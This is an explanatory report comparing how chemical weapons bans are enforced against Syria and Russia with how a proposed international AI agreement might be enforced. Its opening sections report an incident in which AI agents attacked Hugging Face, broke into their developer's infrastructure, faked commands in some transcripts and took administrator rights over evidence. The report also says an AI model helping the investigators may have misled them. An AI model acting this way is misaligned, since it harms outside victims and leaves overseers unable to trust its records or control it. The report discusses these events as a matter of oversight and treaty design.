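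OpenAI also limited the investigation. The investigators could request data but could not search the company's systems. They could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' use of other message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's safeguards were also out of scope, and it could redact any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the inquiry. METR said that, apart from the redactions it flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

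At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected with its own search terms. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, it ran a broader search and gave them 1,196, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each author's transcript. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Inspectors under an AI agreement could use the same method, because a company that hides one set of records may overlook references to it in another.

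The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, though only in small tests. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board much but could not rule this out. A chain of custody normally starts when a person collects an item, but for AI systems that can edit their own records, it would have to start earlier, with logs that the systems cannot access.

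The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR found mistakes in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### When the accused refuses

Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but even an honest investigator is in a weak position if it needs the accused to invite it back.

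Others made broader requests but received less. Members of the House of Representatives asked for OpenAI's incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information. The letter also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website. OpenAI could not have withheld that evidence from the researchers because it was on someone else's server.

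American authorities can compel a company to hand over evidence. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the suit alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents. The suit also claims that nobody knows the full extent because OpenAI has not been transparent. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has published detailed reports. A judge could punish OpenAI if it withheld or destroyed documents.

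International inspectors would have no such judge. If a company refused them, they would have to ask its government to use its powers against the company, and that government might have ordered the forbidden work itself. The inspectors would also have no victim like Hugging Face, which had its own server records and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Outsiders may have no reason to look for a secret training run.

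An AI agreement should therefore require companies to keep training logs and related messages for several years, starting before anyone is accused. An international repository could not copy all these records. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Fifteen days of that review would cost as much as the IIIM's funding gap for 2026.

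A repository should not hold model weights either. Companies and armed forces would refuse to hand them over, and a single store of every member's best models would be a very attractive target for thieves. The company could keep the files and deposit only a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later read the originals on the company's premises, as METR did, and check them against the hashes. For military records, a government could keep an encrypted copy that opens only with both its own key and the repository's.

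Hashes cannot stop a company from deleting a file or writing a false log in the first place, so inspectors would have to compare the logs with chip and power records from outside suppliers. The agreement should also treat missing records, a withheld key or a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, so that the accused could not escape a penalty by destroying evidence. A government with enough to hide might still refuse and accept the penalty.

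## Prosecutions in national courts

The 2014 veto kept the attacks in Syria out of the International Criminal Court (ICC), so any trial has had to take place in a national court. TRT World's *French court upholds arrest warrant for Syria's Assad over war crimes* reports that lawyers had argued the ICC could act despite the veto, on behalf of Syrians forced into Jordan, which is a member. By mid-2024 the ICC had not opened an investigation.

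By early December 2026, no court appeared to have convicted anyone of carrying out or ordering a chemical attack for Assad's government, but a Belgian court had convicted three companies and two managers over chemical exports to Syria.

### What a court needs

A national court can try only what its own law makes a crime. Many European states have written war crimes and crimes against humanity into their criminal codes. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires its members to criminalize the activities it bans, both on their own territory and by their nationals abroad.

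The court also needs jurisdiction, which usually comes from a link to the country, such as the place of the crime or the nationality of the suspect or victim. Universal jurisdiction lets a court try certain grave crimes without any such link. Germany and Sweden have broad universal jurisdiction laws, while France generally requires the suspect to live there. TRT World describes the French investigation of the Ghouta attack as a universal jurisdiction case. But according to Arab News' *A former Assad aide detained in France over 2013 chemical attack*, French prosecutors have jurisdiction because a complainant is a French national. Without her, France might have lacked jurisdiction, since none of the wanted men lived there.

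The evidence must meet a higher standard than the OPCW's investigators apply. The French judges also had no official finding to start from, because no international investigation had named those responsible for Ghouta.

Finally, countries differ on whether a defendant must be present for trial. France can try people in their absence, and in May 2024 a Paris court did so when it sentenced three senior Syrian officials to life in prison in a case unrelated to chemical weapons. Germany and Sweden generally require the defendant to be in court for a serious crime, so their prosecutors must wait until a suspect enters the country or another state hands one over.

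### The French warrants

The Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression and a French-Syrian woman filed the French complaint in 2021. The Open Society Justice Initiative and the Syrian Archive joined the effort, according to The Times of Israel's *Assad-era Syrian general taken into custody in France* (2026). The complaint covers attacks on Adra and Douma on 5 August 2013 and the sarin attack on Ghouta on 21 August.

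In November 2023 the investigating judges issued warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals, Ghassan Abbas and Bassam al-Hassan, on charges of complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Court of Cassation's *Ruling n°1 25 July 2025* (2025) records that the investigation had traced the use of chemical weapons to a specific chain of command under the president's direct orders.

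| Date | Step | Time since the Ghouta attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Complaint filed in Paris | 7 years 6 months |
| 13 November 2023 | First warrants | 10 years 2 months |
| 26 June 2024 | Appeal court upholds the warrant for Assad | 10 years 10 months |
| 25 July 2025 | Court of Cassation annuls it | 11 years 11 months |
| 29 July 2025 | Judges sign a new warrant for Assad | 11 years 11 months |
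| 3 December 2026 | Prosecutors charge al-Hassan | 13 years 3 months |

Most of the ten-year wait for the first warrants passed before anyone filed the complaint. The judges then issued the warrants in less than three years, without access to Syria.

France's anti-terrorism prosecutors were the first to challenge Assad's warrant. In December 2023 they asked the appeal court to rule on its legality, because Assad was still president. Personal immunity protects a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister from foreign criminal courts, whatever the accusation. It is meant to let leaders travel and negotiate, and to stop governments from using their courts against one another's leaders. In 2002 the International Court of Justice relied on this immunity when it told Belgium to cancel a warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, even though the charges included war crimes.

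The Paris appeal court upheld the warrant anyway, on the ground that gassing civilians cannot be part of a head of state's official duties. The victims' lawyers, Jeanne Sulzer and Clémence Witt, said it was the first time a national court had recognised that a serving leader's immunity was not absolute. The ruling was an achievement, but the lack of precedent weakened their case. Customary international law rests on what states generally do, so an exception is hard to establish if no national court has applied it before.

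The prosecutor-general immediately appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court (Lemos 2025, *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*). Its full bench heard the case on 4 July 2025. By then the attorney general at that court wanted the warrant upheld, and suggested that Assad had no immunity because France had stopped regarding him as Syria's legitimate leader in 2012. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *French Court Rules*, the court rejected this and every other argument for an exception. It annulled the warrant on 25 July.

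PBS's *Top French court upholds some of Assad's legal protections* reported that Mazen Darwish, who heads the Syrian Center for Media, said the ruling would encourage other dictators. He has a point, since a leader who expects prosecution now has one more reason to hold on to power. But the attorney general's alternative would have let any government remove a foreign leader's immunity by declaring him illegitimate, and hostile governments could have done the same to French presidents. The Court of Cassation probably stated the existing law correctly, even if that law serves victims badly.

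The practical effect on the French case was small, because Assad had lost his personal immunity when he lost office in December 2024. A former leader keeps only functional immunity, which protects officials for acts they performed on behalf of the state. On the same day, the court ruled that functional immunity does not apply to international crimes. That ruling came in a case concerning Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, according to FIDH (2025), a federation of human rights groups that was a party to the case. Investigating judges could therefore sign a new warrant for Assad four days later. Euronews (2025) counted 17 former Syrian officials wanted under French warrants in four cases, only one of which concerned chemical attacks.

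Assad lives in Moscow, and France cannot make Russia hand him over. France did gain custody of al-Hassan, who had been the link between Assad's office and the research centre that developed the chemical weapons. In October 2026 France asked Lebanon to extradite him, and Lebanese officers arrested him in Beirut on 18 November. He arrived in Paris on 2 December, and prosecutors charged him the next day, according to The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026).

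CNN had found him in a Beirut apartment the year before. The BBC and NPR reported in October 2026 that Lebanon had let him stay under an arrangement involving American authorities, who hoped he would provide information, including about the missing American journalist Austin Tice. If that is right, a valid French warrant went unused because other governments wanted information from him instead. He has not commented publicly on the charges, and a trial could still be years away.

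### German, Swedish and Syrian cases

The same groups of lawyers and researchers filed a complaint with Germany's federal prosecutor in October 2020, over Ghouta and the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun. A similar complaint to the Swedish police followed in April 2021. Neither is known to have led to a trial. The complaints still have some use, because prosecutors can collect testimony from Syrian refugees in both countries and act on it if a suspect turns up.

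Syrian courts have been better able to obtain suspects since Assad fell. In April 2026 the interior minister announced the detention of Adnan Abboud Halawa, a former brigadier general he described as one of the officers most responsible for the Ghouta attack (The National, *Syria detains Assad-era general over sarin gas attack that killed 1,500*, 2026). In May the authorities arrested Khardal Dayyub, a former air force intelligence officer accused of helping with the logistics of the shelling (Fayez, *Syrian authorities arrest Assad-era officer linked to Damascus chemical attacks*, 2026).

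In July, Syria arrested a former officer, Colonel Ahmad Habib Ali, over his alleged role in producing chemical weapons. The Media Line's *Syria Arrests Former Officer Accused of Overseeing Production of Sarin Bombs* reports that he allegedly supervised the production of about 20 bombs, each holding roughly 250 kilograms of sarin, or about five tonnes in all.

Syria's foreign minister said that by 13 October, 18 suspects were in custody and appearing before a specialised court over chemical attacks (UA.News, *Syria says 18 suspects detained over chemical attacks*, 2026). None of the verdicts reported so far is for such an attack. In August a Damascus court sentenced Assad to death in his absence for premeditated murder, torture, arbitrary detention and crimes against humanity, but *Syrian court sentences Assad, his brother to death in absentia* (Altawell, 2026) lists no chemical weapons charge.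 Asharq Al-Awsat reported three more convictions in late November, for torture and armed violence. A second trial naming Assad opened that month with 26 defendants, 24 of them absent.

Syria's death penalty limits what the UN repository can share with Syria and makes cooperation with Europe harder, because European states do not extradite people who could face execution. If Syria excluded the death penalty in these cases, its courts could seek both suspects and evidence from abroad.

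### The Belgian exporters

The only convictions connected to Syria's chemical supplies came from an ordinary customs case. Since July 2013, the EU had required a licence to export isopropanol, which is used to make sarin, to Syria. Three firms in the Antwerp area shipped it there without a licence between May 2014 and December 2016, along with acetone, methanol and another solvent, according to WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018).

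Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) reported that Belgian companies sent 96 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria. Many reports of the case give a larger figure of 168 tonnes, which covers Syria and Lebanon together, according to The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports to Syria*. The Belgian finance ministry said the companies had not listed isopropanol on their shipping documents, so customs brought a case for false declaration.

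The firms answered that they had not known they needed licences and had shipped chemicals to Syria for more than a decade without them. They also said that customs had never refused an export, as The Daily Beast's *Belgian firms sent 96 tons of sarin precursor to Syria* reported. The Antwerp court convicted them in February 2019. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the judgment, gives the penalties:

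| Convicted | Sentence | Payable at once |
|---|---|---|
| AAE Chemie Trading | €346,443 fine | €50,000 |
| Anex Customs | €500,000 fine | €100,000 |
| Danmar Logistics | €75,000 fine | €50,000 |
| A manager of AAE Chemie | Four months in prison, suspended | – |
| A manager of Anex and Danmar | 12 months in prison | – |

The penalties were modest for shipping a sarin ingredient to a government known to have used sarin. The court suspended most of the fines, leaving €200,000 to pay. Anex owed half of that but had gone bankrupt in 2017, so the Belgian state may never have collected that half.

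The case was far easier to prove than an attack. Customs had to show only that the goods had left without the right papers, which the companies' own records and Belgian officials could prove. It did not have to establish who bought the isopropanol in Syria or what they did with it, and no public evidence links these shipments to an attack. The court reached its verdict a little over two years after the last shipment.

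| Where | Accused | Position in early December 2026 | Convictions for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Assad, his brother and several officers | One charged and in custody, the others still wanted | 0 |
| Germany and Sweden | Syrian officials | Complaints filed, no known trial | 0 |
| Syria | 18 detained suspects | Before a specialised court | 0 |
| Belgium | Three exporters and two managers | Convicted in 2019 of export offences | 0 |

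National courts could punish the exporters who had supplied Syria with chemicals years before they could detain anyone who might have ordered their use. The exporters had offices and bank accounts in the country that prosecuted them, while Assad was protected by his army, then by immunity, and finally by living in Moscow.

### Courts and AI companies

AI companies resemble the Antwerp exporters more than Assad, because a large developer has offices, employees, bank accounts and customers in dozens of countries, and a court in any of them may have some power over it. California sued OpenAI about four months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended, whereas no prosecutor had a suspect in custody for the Ghouta attack until more than 12 years after it.

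American prosecutors already bring criminal cases over AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a $160 million smuggling case that the Justice Department announced that December. Prosecutors said he and others had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Smuggling carries up to ten years in prison. As in Antwerp, the court did not need to know what the buyers would do with the goods. It also had no power over the buyers in China, who may have found another supplier.

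The European Commission can impose much larger penalties without a criminal trial. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, or 3,000 times what the Antwerp court ordered the exporters to pay immediately. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it false information or refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Companies can challenge the fines in the EU's courts.

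That power would help enforce an AI agreement only if the EU wrote the agreement's limits into its own law. The EU could then fine an American or Chinese company for a forbidden training run anywhere in the world, provided the company sold models in Europe. Investigators would not have to find or arrest anyone. A company that thought the fine too high could leave the European market, though leaving would also be costly.

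Foreign courts and regulators have less power over a laboratory that serves only its home market. They would also have trouble with a company whose government defended it. After the EU fined Google in September 2025, President Trump threatened trade measures. A European government considering fining an American laboratory for breaking an AI agreement should expect similar threats, and it might impose a smaller fine or none.

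### What courts could not reach

No international crime covers the breach of an AI agreement. The International Criminal Court tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Training a model above an agreed limit does not fit that definition, even if it puts many people in danger, so universal jurisdiction would not apply either. A prosecutor in Paris who learned of a secret training run in another country would have no charge to bring unless France had made such training a crime before the run took place, because criminal law should not punish people for acts that were legal when they did them.

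The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a draft treaty. Its *Article IX* would require each member to punish restricted AI research under national law, with penalties that match the violation and are severe enough to deter. This follows the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A note adds that members might explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build artificial superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth".

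Extending the definition of crimes against humanity would give prosecutors everywhere a basis to act and make it harder for a suspect to find refuge. But the proposed wording would be hard to apply. Most researchers who try to build superintelligence believe it will benefit people, and a prosecutor would have to prove otherwise. An offence defined by an agreed limit, such as knowingly training a model with more than a set amount of compute, would be much easier to prove.

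Changing the court's founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, would also be difficult. A new crime would bind only the members that accepted it, and the United States and China have not joined the court. It would be better to start with national offences and require each member either to prosecute a suspect found on its territory or to extradite them. The UN convention against torture already imposes such a duty.

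State AI programmes would be harder to reach through foreign courts. A foreign court generally cannot hear a claim against a government for exercising its public powers, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Personal immunity would protect a serving president who ordered a forbidden training run, as it protected Assad in 2023. Functional immunity would probably protect lower officials too, such as the head of a secret government laboratory. The French court denied that immunity to Syria's former central banker because he was accused of international crimes, but breaching an AI agreement is not an international crime.

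States could give up some of this protection in the agreement itself. In the Pinochet case of 1999, Britain's highest court held that a former president could not claim functional immunity for torture, because Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the torture convention. An AI agreement could state that officials have no functional immunity for knowingly breaching it. Governments with military AI programmes would resist this, and serving leaders would almost certainly keep their personal immunity. Even so, the head of a state laboratory would have to consider where he could safely travel and whether a later government might hand him over.

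## When the accused state holds the veto: Russia and chemical weapons

Russia can veto penalties against itself, while Syria had to rely on Russia's veto. Since 2018, other governments have accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in England, poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and using toxic chemicals against Ukrainian soldiers, all of which it denies. These cases are a closer guide than Syria to what would happen if the United States or China broke an AI agreement.

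### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. The British government identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed, and blamed Russian intelligence. The three survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after accidental exposure to a container of the poison.

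Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which experts collect samples and independent laboratories analyse them. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) appeared 39 days after the attack. It confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but did not identify its origin or who had used it. The British government drew its conclusions on both points from its own evidence.

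Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and more than 20 allied countries expelled over 100 more. Russia expelled a similar number in return. British prosecutors charged three Russian men, who remain out of reach in Russia, and the EU used its new chemical weapons sanctions against four Russians.

In November 2019 the Convention's members, including Russia, also agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the list of chemicals that members must declare and destroy. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) traces this change to the Skripal case. The Convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the listing mainly added duties to declare these agents and open them to inspection.

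### Navalny, 2020 and 2024

Navalny fell ill in Siberia on 20 August 2020, and doctors in Berlin saved his life. A German military laboratory found a Novichok agent in his body, and French and Swedish laboratories confirmed the finding. OPCW experts then watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples and sent them to two other laboratories. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) reports that the poison resembled the Novichok agents listed in 2019 but was not itself listed, and the OPCW again did not name who was responsible.

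Russia said Germany and the OPCW were obstructing the Russian inquiry by withholding their analyses. It asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia, but the visit never took place. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reports that Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, blamed Russian conditions that were stricter than other countries'. The United States sanctioned Russia's domestic security service and several research institutes in 2021.

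In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put four questions to Russia under Article IX of the Convention, which gives a member ten days to answer questions about its compliance. Meier and Kelle (2021) call this procedure the softest tool in the treaty. The questions treated the poisoning as a possible failure to enforce the ban inside Russia, so Moscow could have answered them without admitting that its own agents were responsible.

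Two days later Russia replied with 235 pages of correspondence, press articles and German parliamentary questions, and asked Western governments its own questions. Britain complained that the reply did not attempt to answer any of the four questions (United Kingdom, 2021). In November, 55 members repeated the request. The exchange did Russia little harm, because the deadline obliged it to respond but nothing happened when the response was useless.

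Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Their *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026) said that poisoning was highly likely to have killed him and that Russia had "the means, motive and opportunity". These were the governments' findings, and the OPCW had not tested the samples.

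Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, suggested that somebody in the West had added the toxin, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. He offered no evidence, but he fairly asked how the samples had reached Western laboratories. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) says somebody smuggled them abroad, so the OPCW could not vouch for their handling as it had in 2020. Russia had custody of Navalny and then of his body, and could have let independent experts examine it.

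According to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider (2026), Tarabrin also argued that toxins cannot be discussed at the OPCW because they fall under the treaty on biological weapons. That argument fails because the Chemical Weapons Convention's list includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Most of Ukraine's allegations concern CS, a tear gas that the Convention allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian drones drop CS grenades to drive soldiers out of trenches and shelters so that other weapons can hit them. It counts more than 14,000 cases since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, and imposed sanctions over it in 2024.

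OPCW experts confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from Ukraine in three reports, issued in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. For the third, they tested seven samples, including grenade shells, soil, vegetation and the remains of a drone, and blamed neither side, according to The Sun's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. Russia objected that Ukraine alone had supplied the samples and that the OPCW had no mandate to investigate (TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for its own assistance mission.

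The OPCW's attribution team covers only Syria. But the 2018 decision that led to the team also lets a member investigating an attack on its own territory ask the OPCW for technical help in identifying the perpetrators. Ukraine used this help to investigate a grenade attack on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka. Its report reached the other members on 17 November 2026, almost 26 months after the attack.

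*Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that the investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel which they say shows a drone dropping the grenade. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, they also traced the grenade from a Russian state manufacturer through a military arsenal to the front. OPCW laboratories had confirmed the presence of CS, and Ukraine says the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met the organisation's standards. But the conclusion that Russian forces were responsible comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

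On 25 November, 34 countries and the EU said the next steps must include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). OPCW members could do this by voting to extend the attribution team's mandate to Ukraine, as they did for Syria in 2018.

### The penalties nobody proposed

No OPCW member appears to have formally proposed suspending Russia or requested a challenge inspection there. In a challenge inspection, one member requires the OPCW to send inspectors to a site in another member state. The accused state cannot veto the inspection, and the Executive Council can stop it only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member had ever requested one by late 2021, according to RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*.

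Experts told RFE/RL that an inspection could easily backfire, because Russia would claim to be innocent if the inspectors found nothing. Inspections were designed for large factories and stockpiles, but a few doses of Novichok can be made in a small laboratory. Russia had already had time to clean any such site, and the treaty would have given it up to four and a half more days after the inspectors arrived in the country. Britain might have improved their chances by using secret intelligence to choose the site, but that could have exposed its source.

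The reasons for not suspending Russia were more political. Meier and Kelle warned in 2021 that the Convention needed Russian cooperation and that Russia might threaten to leave. Notte (2021) reported in *Chemical Weapons Impasse Reflects Russia's Broader Conflict With the West* that Russian officials said they had no intention of leaving, since their opponents would treat it as proof of guilt. But the officials feared a repeat of the "Syria scenario" and hinted at retaliation. Notte expected Western states to feel pressure to go further after invoking Article IX, so as not to look weak, but they went no further than asking questions.

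FDD has called for Russia's suspension since 2023. Its *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny Shows Cost* (February 2026) argued that members should first demand an investigation and inspections, and suspend Russia if it refused. The paper overstates the evidence when it says the OPCW has confirmed that Russia used banned agents, because the OPCW had confirmed only which chemicals were used. But its order of steps is sensible, because refusing inspectors would be a breach that could be established without laboratory evidence.

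### Russia's lost seat

Russia lost its place on the Executive Council in the vote of 29 November 2023, when it came last of four candidates for three Eastern European seats, behind Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania. This left it off the Council for the first time in the OPCW's history (The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023)). It received 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. It lost again in 2024, and in 2025 its vote fell to 51. On 24 November 2026 Russia received 46 votes, while Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

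An election is easier to use than suspension because it needs no finding of a breach, and the ballot is secret, so a government can oppose Russia without Russia knowing. But the result is harder to interpret. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the 2023 vote to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as well as its violations of the Convention. Russia might have lost because of the invasion even if nobody had accused it of using chemical weapons.

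Russia has a reasonable legal complaint. The Convention says that one of Eastern Europe's five seats should go, "as a rule", to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. In TASS's *OPCW struck by political segregation*, Tarabrin claims that Russia is that state and says it has 37 per cent of the region's declared facilities that are subject to inspection. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but after four defeats in a row, Russia's exclusion is beginning to look like normal practice.

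The 2026 election results suggest that suspending Russia might be possible. If all 46 states that voted for Russia opposed suspension, those in favor would need 92 votes in the Conference. Poland and Estonia each received more than that, though many governments that prefer Poland in a secret ballot would abstain from punishing Russia in public. Suspension would normally also need a recommendation from 28 of the Executive Council's 41 members. Tarabrin says that countries with shared military commitments hold more than a third of the seats, which would leave them well short of 28 without votes from other regions.

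### The same tools, used less

| Measure | Syria | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council penalties | Vetoed in 2017 | None put to a vote |
| Official attribution | Ten attacks | None |
| Deadline under Article XII | 90 days, set in 2020 | None |
| Loss of rights in the OPCW | Suspended from 2021 to 2026 | Not suspended, but off the Executive Council since May 2024 |
| OPCW call to restrict exports | 2023 | None |
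| Coalition sanctions | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal charges or warrants abroad | Yes | Yes |
| General Assembly evidence repository | Created in 2016 | None |
| Missile strikes | 2017 and 2018 | None |

Syria and Russia both faced sanctions and criminal cases, which individual governments can start alone. Only Syria faced penalties that required a collective decision, and only Syria was weak enough for other states to bomb. The difference partly reflects the seriousness of the attacks, since Syrian forces killed many civilians with sarin, while the cases against Russia involve attempts to kill particular people and the use of tear gas on the battlefield. But severity does not explain why members appointed an official investigator for Syria and left Ukraine to investigate for itself.

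A pessimist can conclude that the treaty's tools fail against great powers, because the response to the Salisbury poisoning does not appear to have deterred Russia. Many countries expelled Russian diplomats, yet on the Western account Russia poisoned Navalny with a similar agent two and a half years later, killed him with another poison in 2024, and used tear gas throughout the war in Ukraine.

The penalties still hurt Russia. Other countries expelled its diplomats, it lost its seat on the Executive Council, and Russians now make up most of the EU's chemical weapons sanctions list. Russia kept standing for election to the council and protested each time it lost, which suggests that it valued the seat. The other members have kept Russia in a treaty that it helped negotiate and under which it destroyed about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, but they have not got it to obey the ban.

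### If the accused were the United States or China

The United States or China would be harder to isolate than Russia, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the world economy. The governments that led the campaign against Russia are mostly American allies, and many would hesitate to vote against the United States. China is a major trading partner for most of the world. The United States, which opposes international control of AI, would probably not join an agreement that made such votes easy.

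Both would probably also demand permanent seats on the agreement's council, which would remove the one penalty the OPCW's members managed to impose on Russia. The treaty could instead guarantee a seat to any major AI power as long as it admitted inspectors. A state that shut them out would lose its seat automatically, without smaller members having to vote against it.

Inspections should be routine, so that requesting one is not an accusation. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. An AI agreement could set a similar quota for data centres, which are much harder to hide than poison laboratories. A state could still block inspections during a dispute, as Russia did when it refused to resume New START inspections in 2022 after a pause for the pandemic. It suspended its participation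 in the treaty in 2023.

The United States and China would, however, have a reason to comply that Russia lacked. Each would badly want to know what AI systems the other was training, whereas Russia gained little from knowing that Britain had no Novichok. If China shut out American inspectors, the United States could immediately shut out Chinese ones without asking the Security Council or any other body. The threat would work only while both governments valued inspections more than the freedom to train in secret, and carrying it out would end inspections in both countries.

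## How proposed AI agreements would punish a breach

Researchers have drafted AI agreements that include penalties besides each party's threat to shut out the other's inspectors, but no government has adopted any of these drafts.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can estimate in advance how many operations a run will need. Members would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building.

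These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. A 16-chip cluster outside the monitored buildings would need two years at full theoretical speed, or about four at half speed, to perform 10²⁴ operations. A numerical limit makes a breach easy to define, but someone would still have to detect it.

A second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It has the same training limits and penalties, often in the same words, and differs mainly in who decides.

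### Who could block a finding

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would start with two members, the United States and China. All its "proactive" decisions would need consensus, and these seem to include declaring a breach and ordering a penalty. The draft does not require an accused member to stand aside. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, and could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory.

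Scher and colleagues defend this design by arguing that no AI agreement can work without the two leading powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other states to join the Council later, including some with special leverage over AI development. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate because of ASML's chipmaking machines. But every new member would add a veto, and states outside the Council would have duties under the agreement without a vote on how to enforce it.

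Some of the vetoes in this draft would restrain the great powers. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could stop it by refusing to sign. But if the run were secret, disagreement would help the violator, because the Council would have to agree before it could inspect the site or punish anyone.

New START shows that a two-member body that works by consensus can stop functioning. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that the treaty's commission of American and Russian officials last met in October 2021. When the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, no third party could rule on the accusation. Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June, a penalty it could impose alone.

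*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Each member would have one vote, and a majority could declare a breach or approve an inspection. If all 15 voted, eight votes would be enough, so neither the United States nor China could block a decision by itself. Both might refuse to join for that reason. The United States in particular is unlikely to let eight other governments order it to give up its chips.

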